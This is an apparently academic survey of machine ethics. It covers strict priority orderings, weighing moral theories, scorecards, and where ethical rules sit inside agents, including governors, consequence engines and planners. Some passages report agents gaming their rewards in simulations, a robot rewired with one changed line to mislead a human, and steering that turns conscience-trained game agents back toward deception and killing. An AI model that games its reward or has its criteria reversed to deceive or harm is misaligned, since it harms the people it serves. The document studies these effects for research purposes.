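Some moral considerations don't seem to trade off against others. A strict priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, ranks options by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. If keeping promises comes first, the vehicle picks KEEP whether the town has 7 people or 7,000. Unlike a hard constraint, which can rule out every option, a priority ordering always leaves at least one. If every available trip breaks a promise, the trips tie on that criterion and the vehicle takes the one that serves the most people.

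A large weight can usually imitate strict priority up to a point. At *w* = 5, the vehicle acts as if promises came first until the town has more than 9 people. Razzaq and colleagues describe how the imitation can be exact if each cost is a whole number with a known maximum. A designer can then make the weights so unequal that lower-priority costs never add up to one unit of a higher-priority cost. With two costs from 0 to 9, weights of 10 and 1 are enough. The score works like a two-digit number, so costs of 3 and 9 (39) are better than costs of 4 and 0 (40). MoralityGym weights its ranked rules in a similar way.

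The trick fails when costs can take any value on a continuous scale. Razzaq and colleagues prove that no scoring formula, weighted or not, can represent a strict priority over such costs. Each value of the top cost would need its own interval of scores, so that the second cost could rank the options that share that value, and there are too many values for all these intervals to fit on the number line without overlapping.

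In practice, two simulated routes almost never tie exactly on exposure to a hazard, so the second criterion almost never matters. Razzaq and colleagues therefore treat options within a chosen tolerance of the best as tied. With two criteria, the loss on the first is at most the tolerance. With three, such as safety, then fairness, then cost, the tolerance on safety can let in an option that is slightly less safe but much fairer. That option then sets the standard for the fairness comparison and can eliminate the true best choice, and the result on cost can be arbitrarily bad.

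### Weighing whole moral theories

So far the weights have expressed how much each consideration matters within one outlook. A designer who can't decide between utilitarianism and deontology could instead weight the theories. Each weight is then a *credence*, the probability that the theory is correct.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, using gridworld versions of the trolley problem. In the classic version, a trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent diverts it, in which case it hits one bystander. Their utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −*X*. Their deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0.

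The obvious method is to multiply each theory's values by its credence and add the results. If the credence in utilitarianism is *c*, diverting always totals −1 and doing nothing totals −*cX*, so the agent diverts when *X* is greater than 1/*c*. At a credence of 10%, it diverts only if more than 10 people are on the track. This threshold depends on both theories using the same units. If deontology's value for causing harm were −100 instead of −1, the agent would need more than 901 people. Nothing about deontology makes −1 more correct than −100, and Ecoffet and Lehman think the theories may be fundamentally incomparable.

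An older toy problem, "Cake or Death", shows the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) describes an agent that doesn't know whether the true ethics gives a reward of 1 for baking a cake or a reward of 3 for killing. If it had to choose immediately, it would kill even when 70% sure that baking was right, because the expected reward for killing (0.3 × 3 = 0.9) is higher than for baking (0.7 × 1 = 0.7).

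Ecoffet and Lehman's remedy is to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of its units. One of their two methods, *Nash voting*, trains a separate program for each theory, gives each program the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and scales the votes by credence. In the classic trolley problem, each program used its whole budget on its preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence determined the outcome however many people were on the track. The number of people affected the outcome when the same budget had to cover two trolley problems in a row.

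Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another version, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

| | Push the man | Divert towards 2 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontological value | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting is nobody's favourite, but it is a reasonable middle course when *X* is large. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it.

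*Variance voting* prevents these tactics. It divides each theory's values by their typical spread across the available actions, multiplies them by the theory's credence and adds the results. This method did choose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, and chose it more often as *X* rose. But it has the same weakness as the relief vehicle's rescaling. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to the utilitarian and −10 to the deontologist. Neither theory would ever recommend this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The extra action increases the spread of the utilitarian values far more than that of the deontological ones, so the utilitarian objection to letting *X* people be hit counts for less after the division. If *X* is always 5, a calculation from their values shows that diverting the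 trolley requires a utilitarian credence of 50% without the doomsday action and about 89% with it.

Nash voting didn't have this problem. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow explains why neither method has every desirable property. Any voting rule without randomness that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let a single voter dictate the result. Ecoffet and Lehman don't say which method is better. A tester can't predict a choice from "60% utilitarian" until the designer also says how the theories combine and which actions were on the list.

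*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exchange rate between theories by ranking them instead of giving them credences. Its planner looks for a sequence of actions under uncertainty, and a higher-ranked theory takes precedence over a lower one. When theories of the same rank disagree, the planner uses *hypothetical retrospection*, which compares options by considering each possible outcome and checking whether the decision would look defensible in hindsight, given what the agent knew when it acted. The test case is whether to steal insulin for somebody who needs it.

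This design has no credence to vary, so a tester would have to change the ranking of theories and predict which plans change with it. Strict priority is also blunt, because a slight preference under a higher-ranked theory can override a strong preference under a lower-ranked one. Whether that is better than an arbitrary exchange rate between theories depends on how confident the designer is in the ranking.

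Philosophers have also proposed dividing resources, where possible, in proportion to one's credence in each moral theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss this approach in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, using donations split among the charities that different theories recommend. The relief vehicle can't split its only trip, but a fleet could divide its trips. With ten trips and credences of 60% and 40%, it would send six one way and four the other, whereas a weighted sum would usually send all ten to the same place. If a tester varied the credences, the fleet's split would change gradually instead of jumping, and the tester could mistake that gradual change for noise.

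*Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that an agent may have to adjust on the spot the credences that its designer obtained from simulated scenarios. Consequentialist theories, for example, work poorly when time and computing power are short or when remote consequences are very uncertain. Abel and colleagues discuss a problem with updating credences under a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, in which the agent maximises a sum weighted by its current credences. Such an agent can have a reason to avoid evidence, because the evidence would change its credences and lead to later choices that score badly on the current sum. Abel and colleagues instead treat the correct ethics as a hidden fact about the world. The objective then stays the same while the agent's beliefs about it improve, and learning has a value of its own.

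### Recovering weights from choices

A tester who doesn't know an agent's weights can try to infer them. If the vehicle picks SWITCH, its promise weight is at most 3, and every value from 0 to 3 explains the choice equally well. More cases narrow the range. If it picks SWITCH when the town has 7 people and KEEP when it has 6, the weight lies between 2 and 3. Distinguishing 2.2 from 2.8 requires a different case, such as two broken promises against five extra people, where the choice changes at a weight of 2.5.

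Ecoffet and Lehman point out that multiplying all of a theory's values by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves its preferences unchanged. A tester can therefore infer only the ratios between weights from an agent's choices, and always has to set the unit by fixing one weight. The relief formula does this by giving each person served a weight of 1.

Inferring weights from choices works well when the agent maximises a weighted sum, the tester has measured the right considerations, and the cases vary them independently. It fails in some ordinary situations. If every broken promise also causes a late delivery, the agent's choices cannot show how much of the penalty is for the promise and how much is for the delay. Always picking KEEP is consistent with any sufficiently high promise weight, but also with a strict priority for promises or a vehicle whose map shows only one road.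 An agent that picks (10, 0) over (4, 4) and (0, 10) shows only that its weight on the first criterion is at least 0.5.

Choices can also show that no weight fits. If a vehicle breaks its promise for 6 people but keeps it for 7, either it is not maximising this score at any *w* or it is making mistakes. This finding is more definite than a good fit, because many other explanations may fit the same choices equally well.

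Abel and colleagues describe MedEthEx, an early program for medical dilemmas that inferred the order of importance of a list of duties from cases people had already decided. They also suggest that an agent could learn the ethics its users want through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. In both approaches, the designer still has to choose which duties to list or which possible rewards to consider.

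It also matters whose choices supply the evidence. Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* distinguishes moral aggregation, which combines values or handles uncertainty, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. Both can use the same arithmetic. Ecoffet and Lehman would let a designer set credences by surveying stakeholders. A weight of 0.4 might then mean that 40% of people accept a theory, even if nobody is 40% sure of it.

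### A scorecard with five parts

Testers face the same problems when they combine several measurements into one rating. In *EEFA*, Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026) propose a scorecard for AI agents that covers five dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Preserving human autonomy | 25% |
| Avoiding harm | 25% |
| Transparency and non-deception | 20% |
| Privacy | 15% |
| Accountability and traceability | 15% |

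Each dimension has four or five sub-criteria. A rater looks at what the agent did, including its tool calls and messages, and gives each sub-criterion 0 (absent or violated), 1 (partial) or 2 (consistent). Each dimension's score is its share of the maximum points, scaled to 10, and the overall rating is the weighted sum of the five scores.

An agent that gets 0 for harm avoidance and 10 on every other dimension has an overall rating of 7.5 out of 10, which is higher than that of an agent that gets 7 on every dimension. The same thing can happen inside a dimension. Harm avoidance has four sub-criteria, including refusing to do direct harm. An agent that gets 0 for that and full marks for the other three still scores 7.5 on harm avoidance. If it has 10 on the other dimensions, its overall rating is about 9.4.

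Changing the weights doesn't fix this. If harm avoidance had 40% of the total, the harmful but otherwise perfect agent would still get 6. A tester could set a minimum for each dimension, so that an agent below it fails whatever its total, or could report the lowest score next to the average. Both would make part of the scorecard more like a rule. Pallikala and Hariprasad's formula has no such minimum, though they say that a rating can't replace a risk analysis for the particular use, and they ask raters to publish the evidence with the scores.

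EEFA is a proposal with no measured results yet. The plan is to have two raters apply it independently, with a target for their agreement, and to try it on twelve existing benchmarks and three agents. The proposal describes the weights as a design choice and recommends testing alternatives. This test is easy to run and worth requiring of any scorecard, because if a small change in the weights reverses the order of two agents, their ranking reflects the choice of weights more than the agents themselves.

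### Learning a stakeholder's preferences

A tester can try to learn what the people affected care about, rather than choosing the weights. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for systems that are expensive to test, where each simulation must be informative.

The method has two layers. The first is a statistical model that predicts measurable outcomes, such as cost, from the details of a scenario. The second predicts how much a stakeholder would like those outcomes. Because this preference can't be measured directly, the second model learns from comparisons in which the stakeholder sees two sets of outcomes and picks one. Both models are Gaussian processes, which give a measure of uncertainty with each prediction.

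SEED-SET chooses the next scenarios by adding up how much each would reveal about the outcomes, how much it would reveal about the stakeholder's preferences, and the predicted strength of the stakeholder's preference for the result. The last term steers the search towards cases the stakeholder cares about, while the first two keep it from narrowing too early.

The main case study concerns where to install small energy sources in standard model power grids with 5 or 30 connection points. Each plan is measured on four outcomes: evenness of voltage, cost, service to neglected areas and resilience. The stakeholder puts neglected areas first and cost second. On the larger grid, a method that tried to learn preferences directly from the 40 details of each plan made little progress, while SEED-SET found plans with higher preference scores than every competing method. When Parashar and colleagues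 described a stakeholder who cared mainly about cost, the search moved to cheap plans that did less for neglected areas.

In the other two simulations, "preferred" refers to harder tests rather than better conduct. In one, a drone decides whether to spray fire retardant on buildings, and the stakeholder prefers scenarios with *high* chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading. In the other, a route planner is tested, and the preferred trips are long and pass near schools and crowds of pedestrians. A high score in the fire study means that SEED-SET has found a demanding situation, not that the drone handled it well.

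Parashar and colleagues report gains of up to 2 times in optimal test candidates and 1.25 times in coverage of the possible scenarios. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, served as the stakeholder, with written instructions about what to prefer. "Optimal" means a high value on a formula that they wrote by hand to approximate those instructions. For the grid, the formula was service to neglected areas minus half the cost.

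The instructions and the formula are different criteria. GPT-4o had to favour the plan that did more for neglected areas, unless the two plans' scores for this were within 0.5 of each other, when it had to favour the cheaper one. Suppose plans A, B and C score 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0 for neglected areas and cost 3, 2 and 1. Following the instructions, GPT-4o would prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. No fixed score can represent such circular preferences, but SEED-SET assumes that one determines the choices. Parashar and colleagues checked the formula against ratings built from many of GPT-4o's comparisons on the grids, and the trends roughly matched. The mismatch may therefore seldom matter in their data, but a tester who wants to recover a stakeholder's weights should first check for circular preferences.

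In the fire study, they also varied the model, its randomness and the wording of the prompt. The average preference score stayed between 5.2 and 5.4, with a spread of just under 0.6. This is good evidence that the search doesn't depend on one prompt. It can't show that GPT-4o judges as residents or firefighters would, because every version received much the same criterion and no residents or firefighters took part.

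The closest thing to a check against human behaviour uses data on real travel choices between Sydney and Melbourne. GPT-4o was given 12 travellers as examples and judged which of two simulated travellers was more likely to fly. The simulated flyers resembled the real ones in average travel time (115 against 125 minutes) and party size, but they waited an average of 87 minutes at the terminal, against 47 for the real flyers. Parashar and colleagues attribute this gap to the simulator generating long waits too often. That may be right, but then the comparison can't show whether a mismatch arises because GPT-4o judges differently from real travellers or because the simulator represents their choices poorly.

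## Where ethical criteria can sit in an agent

The position of a rule or weight inside an agent limits how it can affect decisions. A component that receives only finished decisions can block a bad one, but it can't find a better option that the planner never evaluated. Designers have put ethical criteria in four main places: a filter on the chosen action, a module that compares predicted consequences, the planner itself, and the reward from which the agent learns. Several recent systems combine these approaches.

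### A filter on the chosen action

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a module for autonomous weapons, sits between the controller that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It receives a proposed attack, sensor data and a list of constraints. Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation with a logical condition, such as "the target is identified and stands close to a cultural landmark".

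The governor checks the prohibitions first. If any applies, it suppresses the attack, the aircraft resumes its mission, and the planning system receives the reason so it can replan. If none applies, the governor still blocks the attack unless at least one obligation requires it. In one simulated test, an unmanned aircraft came across enemy soldiers at a funeral. The controller proposed an attack, as it did for every identified target, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

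In another test, the governor did more than filter. A convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi, and an obligation to engage convoys applied. The governor searched the available weapons and release points for the combination that would cause the least collateral damage. It chose one that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. Because this search compares options before the aircraft acts, the governor has a built-in criterion here. Arkin's wider design also combines the two approaches. Its abstract, quoted in FoAM's *Robot ethics*, recommends both suppressing unethical behaviour after the fact and designing behaviour with ethical constraints from the start.

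A governor can work only with the facts it receives, so it can't protect a hospital that the sensors missed. It also needs a harmless default action. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, object that an agent that has only rules cannot decide when those rules contradict each other. Arkin's governor avoids this problem because prohibitions take precedence and the aircraft can always hold fire. A rescue robot has no harmless default, because blocking every harmful action does not rescue a drowning person.

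### Comparing predicted consequences

The roboticist Alan Winfield's consequence engine works on all the robot's options at once. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot that carries a simulation of itself and its surroundings. For each action it could take next, the engine simulates the result and rates the danger to everyone present, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Their example has a human walking towards a hole:

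| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The engine recommends whichever action is least dangerous for the human. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, it recommends the actions that are safe for the robot. In this case, the least dangerous action for the human is "ahead right", which makes the robot bump into the human before the human reaches the hole.

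The engine is a separate module, and the robot can run without it. But the engine makes its comparison before the robot chooses an action, so the criterion is built into the robot as a whole. A criterion kept in a separate component therefore need not be applied after the agent chooses an action.

Winfield and colleagues tested the design on small wheeled robots, with a second robot standing in for the human and a virtual hole in the floor. Twice a second, the engine predicted the results of about 30 possible actions over the next ten seconds. With one companion, the robot intercepted it in every run. When two companions headed for the hole at once, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. In the other runs it saved neither, because the engine gave neither companion priority and the robot tried to reach both. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, describes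 one such run as "really great dithering". Most of the successes came from noise, when one companion started slightly earlier or closer and the engine detected that danger first.

The dithering robot seems to have followed its criterion at each half-second step, so a checker that examined each step separately would have missed the failure. The criterion did not require the robot to finish a rescue it had begun.

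### One changed line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used a similar engine to show that a helpful robot differs little from a harmful one. Two humanoid robots played a version of the shell game. One played a human who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other was an assistant that knew the answer. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button, and it predicted where both robots would end up in each case.

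For each player, the assistant turned the predicted distance *d* from the wrong button, in metres, into a desirability value:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The value is about 0.08 for a player standing on the wrong button and almost 1 for a player a metre away. One further line of code determined whose value counted:

| Value the assistant maximised | What it did |
|---|---|
| Human's *q* | Pointed to the correct button when the human was heading for the wrong one |
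| Its own *q* | Walked to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| Minus the human's *q* | Pointed to the wrong button when the human was heading for the correct one |

This is good evidence that the criterion causally affects the agent's decisions, because the options and predictions stayed the same, only the criterion changed, and the behaviour changed as the new criterion required. The experiment also shows that the criterion can be separated from the knowledge it draws on. An assistant has to know what would hurt the human in order to prevent it, and removing its ethics would leave that knowledge in place.

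A robot can be reversible without a separate ethical layer. The relief vehicle has no such layer, but if somebody changed the minus sign in its score to a plus, its planner would look for plans that break promises. A separate layer does make the line of code to change easier to find. What an attacker can do with the layer depends on what it controls. If someone tampered with a filter that can only reject actions, it might let harmful ones through, but it couldn't search for them as a consequence engine could.

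The first version of Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* advocated ethical robots, backed by legislation. The published version (2018) reports the same experiments but concludes that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about giving driverless cars ethical decision-making at all. It warns about dishonest manufacturers, settings that users can adjust, and hackers who change the rules of a whole fleet. Winfield acknowledged the change of mind in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, published on Robohub. The advice against adjustable settings makes testing harder, because testers need to change a criterion to find out whether decisions depend on it. One way around this is to make the weights adjustable in the test version and lock them before release.

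### A rule inside the planner

A planner with a built-in rule takes a model of the world, a task and the rule, and produces a plan that already complies. The ethically compliant planners of Svegliato and colleagues work this way. The rows below use the relief vehicle to show what this changes for an observer. In each row, the zone rule is in force and the vehicle otherwise tries to serve as many people as possible.

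| Where the zone rule acts | Logged positions | People served |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at the zone boundary | depot, gate | 0 |
| Filter before departure, taking the next-best plan | depot, bridge, town | 7 |
| Inside the planner | depot, bridge, town | 7 |

The vehicle with the boundary filter wastes its only trip, because it sets out for the camp, stops at the gate and has no fuel left to go anywhere else. All three vehicles obey the rule, so counting violations doesn't distinguish them, but the position log shows which one has the boundary filter.

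The other two vehicles again make the same trip. Observing more of their choices can't distinguish them if the planner ranks every option and its ranking of any two options doesn't depend on what else is available. In that case, going down the list to the first permitted option gives the same answer as deleting the forbidden options and taking the best of the rest.

A tester therefore has to look for cases where those conditions fail. One is the rescaling problem, in which the choice at a promise weight of 0.8 depended on whether CROSS was removed before or after rescaling. Another is an incomplete list of plans. Suppose the planner passes only its three best plans to the filter, and all three take roads through the zone to the camp. The filter rejects them all, and the vehicle stays at the depot. A planner with the rule built in leaves those roads off its list, so it finds a plan that goes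 to the town. A cruder filter that always replaces CROSS with SWITCH is easier to detect, because a sweep of the promise weight exposes it.

Planning is also limited by the information available when the plan is made. If the zone closes after the vehicle leaves the depot, a planner that checked the map there will send the vehicle in, but a filter at the boundary will stop it, so there is reason to have both a planner and a filter.

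### A reward that shapes learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number for each result and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring higher totals. Designers can add ethical terms to that number, such as a penalty each time the relief vehicle enters the zone. Training produces a policy that may keep the vehicle out of the zone without storing a rule or checking anything, so it is easy to observe that the vehicle conforms to a rule but hard to establish that it uses the rule to decide.

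The main danger is that the agent learns exactly the behavior that is rewarded. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, trained a simulated delivery robot on a reward for deliveries and rescues. When the robot was next to its delivery point and someone was in the water, it walked around the point to avoid making the delivery. This was probably because each training episode ended with the delivery, which ruled out any later rescue.

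*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses a language model to supply the ethical part of the reward. Its system, AMULED, starts with an agent that has already learned its task, such as finding milk quickly in a room full of babies, some of them crying. The language model receives a description of the situation and assigns each possible action a probability of being the right choice under each of five moral perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics.

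An ethical layer measures how much the five sets of probabilities disagree, then combines them into one using that measure and Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from several sources. The result serves as an extra reward while the agent trains further. Another term in the reward penalises the agent for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Dubey and colleagues tested several language models and ways of combining the judgements. They report better consistency and adaptability, and less need for hand-written ethical rewards. However, combining the judgements may overstate confidence. In its standard form, Dempster's rule multiplies the probabilities from the different sources and rescales the result. If all five perspectives give one of two actions a probability of 60%, the combined figure is about 88%. That increase would be justified if the judgements were independent,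 but they all come from the same language model, which may make the same mistake each time.

AMULED adds ethics after the agent has learned its task but before it makes the decisions a tester would observe. The five judgements change the policy during training rather than filtering the agent's decisions afterwards. They are built in only in the sense that they helped form the agent's preferences. To find out how the agent would behave without care ethics, a tester would have to repeat the ethical training without it.

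### An agent that learns reasons

Dargasz's main proposal is the reason-based artificial moral agent, whose ethics are explicit. The agent is a simulated robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may push people off if it collides with them, and people may fall into the water and drown. At each step the simulator supplies the morally relevant facts, such as "there is a person on the bridge" or "there is a person in the water". A reasoning unit contains rules that link these facts to obligations, plus a priority order for resolving conflicts.

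The agent starts with no rules. A "moral judge", in these experiments a program with fixed views, watches it act. When the agent neglects an obligation, the judge supplies the obligation and the fact that gives rise to it. The agent adds this rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it had just followed.

If the agent is obliged to rescue someone, a neural network trained only for rescues takes control, so the duty to rescue is built into that network. If the agent is only obliged to avoid pushing people, the delivery network keeps control, but a filter called a "moral shield" selects that network's highest-ranked move that isn't likely to push anyone.

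Dargasz compared this agent with one trained on a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and pushes, each over 1,000 episodes:

| | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a delivery | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent pushed somebody exactly as often as its two duties conflicted, as the judge had taught it to do by putting rescue first. The reward-trained agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people fell in and waited there instead of finishing its delivery, which explains its larger number of rescues. The reward-trained agent achieved clearly better outcomes, but it relied on the details of this one simulation, and a tester has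 no list of its reasons to inspect.

The reason-based agent's strict priorities also make it insensitive to probability. Dargasz ran the conflict 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the other person in. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed someone 456 times and completed 761 rescues. At 30%, it pushed someone 450 times but completed only 413 rescues. Dargasz argues that the priority remains sound for a judge who doesn't know these probabilities. That is a fair defence of the judge, but an agent meant to weigh benefits and harms would need to respond to changes in the probabilities.

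In Dargasz's experiments, the shield also caused a failure like the relief vehicle's wasted trip. In a world with two bridges, a stationary person blocked the shorter one. Dargasz first trained the delivery network without the shield and then switched the shield on. The agent pushed nobody, but it kept trying to enter the blocked bridge, the shield kept stopping it, and it made no deliveries in 1,000 attempts. When Dargasz trained the network with the shield already on, the agent took the other bridge and delivered every time, again without pushing anyone.

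The shield replaced the forbidden move with the next-best one, but the agent remained stuck because the shield replaced single steps rather than whole plans. At the next step, the delivery network steered the agent toward the same bridge again. The experiment also shows that a filter can influence training. With the shield on during training, the network learned a route that the shield would allow. Switching the shield off afterwards would show how far the network had itself learned the restriction.

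### Steering a trained agent at run time

Mujtaba and colleagues leave the trained agent as it is and alter its probabilities just before it acts. Their agents play the MACHIAVELLI text games. One network, trained only to earn points, gives each available action a probability. Separate classifiers, small language models trained on the benchmark's labels, estimate whether each action involves, say, stealing or killing. The agent then draws its action from a mixture:

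*P*(action) = (1 − α) × *P*(action from the trained network) + α × *P*(action from the classifiers)

Suppose the network gives stealing 80% and paying 20%, and the classifiers give them 10% and 90%. At α = 0.5 the agent steals with probability 45%. The two actions are equally likely at α = 0.43, so α has a tipping point just as the promise weight does.

The steering reduced violations, but the agents also scored far fewer points. The table compares the steered agents with the random and points-trained players from the same ten games, using the same scale for violations.

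| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| The same, steered at α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| The same, steered at α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 |

The artificial conscience is a classifier that penalises harmful actions during training. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their steering method aligns agents better, and it produces slightly fewer violations overall. But the agent trained with a conscience kept 93% of the points, while steering at α = 0.5 kept about half. An agent trained with the penalty can find other ways to score, whereas steering can only pull an agent away from the ways it already knows.

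The comparison isn't quite even, because each steered agent targeted a single type of violation. Steering could reduce that type much more than a conscience did. Agents steered fully against killing scored 50 for killing, compared with 102 for those with a conscience.

The steering is built in if "the agent" means the whole system, which uses the ethical labels before it picks an action, but not if it means only the trained network, which never uses them. A tester can change α between two moves and see the effect at once, which isn't possible with AMULED or the artificial conscience.

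Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the method in reverse, steering agents trained with a conscience towards violations. Deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the level of agents trained only for points, while stealing, trespassing and unfairness rose less. Training ethics into these agents therefore didn't protect them from the kind of reversal that Vanderelst and Winfield achieved with one line of code.

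### For and against a separate module

The best argument for a separate module is that other people can examine it. Engineers can use a model checker, which explores every state a program can reach, to test whether a stated property always holds. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, report that Louise Dennis and colleagues rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine as a program that could be model-checked and verified its operation this way. Dyoub and Lisi add that very few projects in machine ethics support their claims with formal proof.

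Dyoub and Lisi's own method looks for gaps, contradictions, circular chains and duplicates in a set of ethical rules. If one rule sends the relief vehicle to the camp whenever people there are ill, and another forbids using the only road there, their method could find the contradiction before the vehicle leaves, but it couldn't determine which rule should take priority.

A proof about a module also covers only what the module controls. Alves and colleagues put ethical reasoning in a separate agent, partly so that it might one day monitor several cars. They plan to check whether its recommendations always lead to safety for the road user. But the agent driving the car can reject a recommendation, so the proof would have to include the driving agent too. Similarly, a proof that a consequence engine always picks the least dangerous option does not show that its simulator predicts the danger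 correctly.

Modules are also easier to replace. When people in Dargasz's simulation began falling in at a different place, replacing the rescue network was enough. The reward-trained agent needed its ethical weighting recalculated and then had to be completely retrained.

The case for integration is that ethics should influence which options the agent considers. The results also favour integration on performance, since the agent that learned with the shield on found the open bridge and the agents that learned with a conscience kept most of their points. A duty to help also seems to need some form of integration, because an agent can fulfil it only by coming up with a helpful action.

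For a plain prohibition such as the zone rule, the two approaches work well together. The designer can put the rule in the planner, so that the vehicle heads for the town from the start, and add a simple, verified filter in case the planner fails. The tester can then use the filter's log to test the planner. If the filter keeps blocking routes through the zone, the planner isn't applying the rule. If it never blocks one, the tester still has to check that some trips offered a shortcut through the zone.

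## Simulation experiments with agents whose ethics were programmed

Programmers who write an ethical criterion into an agent know what the agent is supposed to do, so they can run it and check whether it does. At least four projects have done this with several ethical theories side by side. The projects' results often depend less on the theory an agent is named after than on details of the code, such as which victims a rescue vehicle may consider.

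### Five rescue vehicles

In the simulation by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, a vehicle has orders to fetch a particular victim and may come across others on the way. The map is a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five 4-by-4 hazard zones placed at random. The vehicle must pick up a victim within 45 time units, and it can carry two people at once to a safe haven in the corner. All five versions of the vehicle have the same planner and orders, and differ only in when they may change the plan during the trip.

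| Agent | Picks up extra victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no |
| Deontic | no | yes | no |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes |

The utilitarian agent scores each state of the world with a weighted sum:

*U* = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

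When the agent's next step is a move and it has a free place, it looks for waiting victims within five cells. For each one, it works out the state it would be in just after picking that person up. If that state scores higher than the current one, the agent puts the detour at the front of its task list and rebuilds the rest of the plan.

Picking someone up adds 50 points and a detour of five safe cells subtracts only 5, so the agent will accept almost any victim it considers. The calculation also stops at the pick-up, so it usually leaves out the 100 points lost if the detour makes the vehicle too late for the assigned victim and that victim dies. In the example from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, a vehicle on its way to John detours to pick up Sheila and misses John's deadline.

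The deontic agent replaces its planned next step if that step leads into a hazard zone and an alternative doesn't. The utilitarian-deontic agent detours for an extra victim only if the victim is outside the hazard zones and the detour raises the score. The dutiful agent applies the same conditions, but must also still be able to reach the assigned victim in time.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 random maps. They recorded whether the assigned rescue succeeded, how many victims reached the haven, how many moves ended in a hazard cell and how long the mission took.

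### Removing the time penalty

At first, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. The deontic agent completed the assigned rescue at a rate of 0.813, compared with 0.726 for the amoral agent. The delay explains the difference. Driving straight across a hazard zone took 24 time units, while going around an isolated one took about 8. The amoral agent ignored hazards when it chose its route, so it often arrived too late.

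Muñoz-Avila and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the delay. Entering a hazard cell still counted as a violation, but it took no longer than any other move.

| Agent | Assigned rescues, with penalty | Assigned rescues, without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | low | 0.507 |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 |
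| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 |

The penalty had hidden the rule's effect on rescues. Without the penalty, the deontic agent failed in about 19 of every 100 assigned rescues, and the amoral agent never failed. Most of those failures probably occurred because the victim was inside a zone that the deontic agent never enters. Five random zones cover about 18% of the grid on average, allowing for overlaps, so if the victims' positions are also random, about 18% of the assigned victims are inside a zone.

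When breaking a rule has a practical disadvantage, removing that disadvantage is a useful control. If entering a hazard zone no longer causes a delay, an agent that stayed out only to save time should start driving through, while an agent with the rule should still stay out. The three agents with the hazard rule committed no violations with or without the delay.

However, the experiment lacked a useful comparison with a vehicle that had no rule and planned the fastest route. The amoral agent drove through hazards even when they were slow to cross, so nobody would have mistaken it for an agent with a rule. The fastest-route vehicle would have been harder to distinguish, because it would have behaved much like the deontic agent when the penalty applied and like the amoral agent when it did not.

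### How integrated the ethics is

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe their agents' moral reasoning as embedded in planning. That description fits the extra rescues, because the utilitarian score adds a new goal and the agent rebuilds its plan around it. A filter that can only block actions could not do this.

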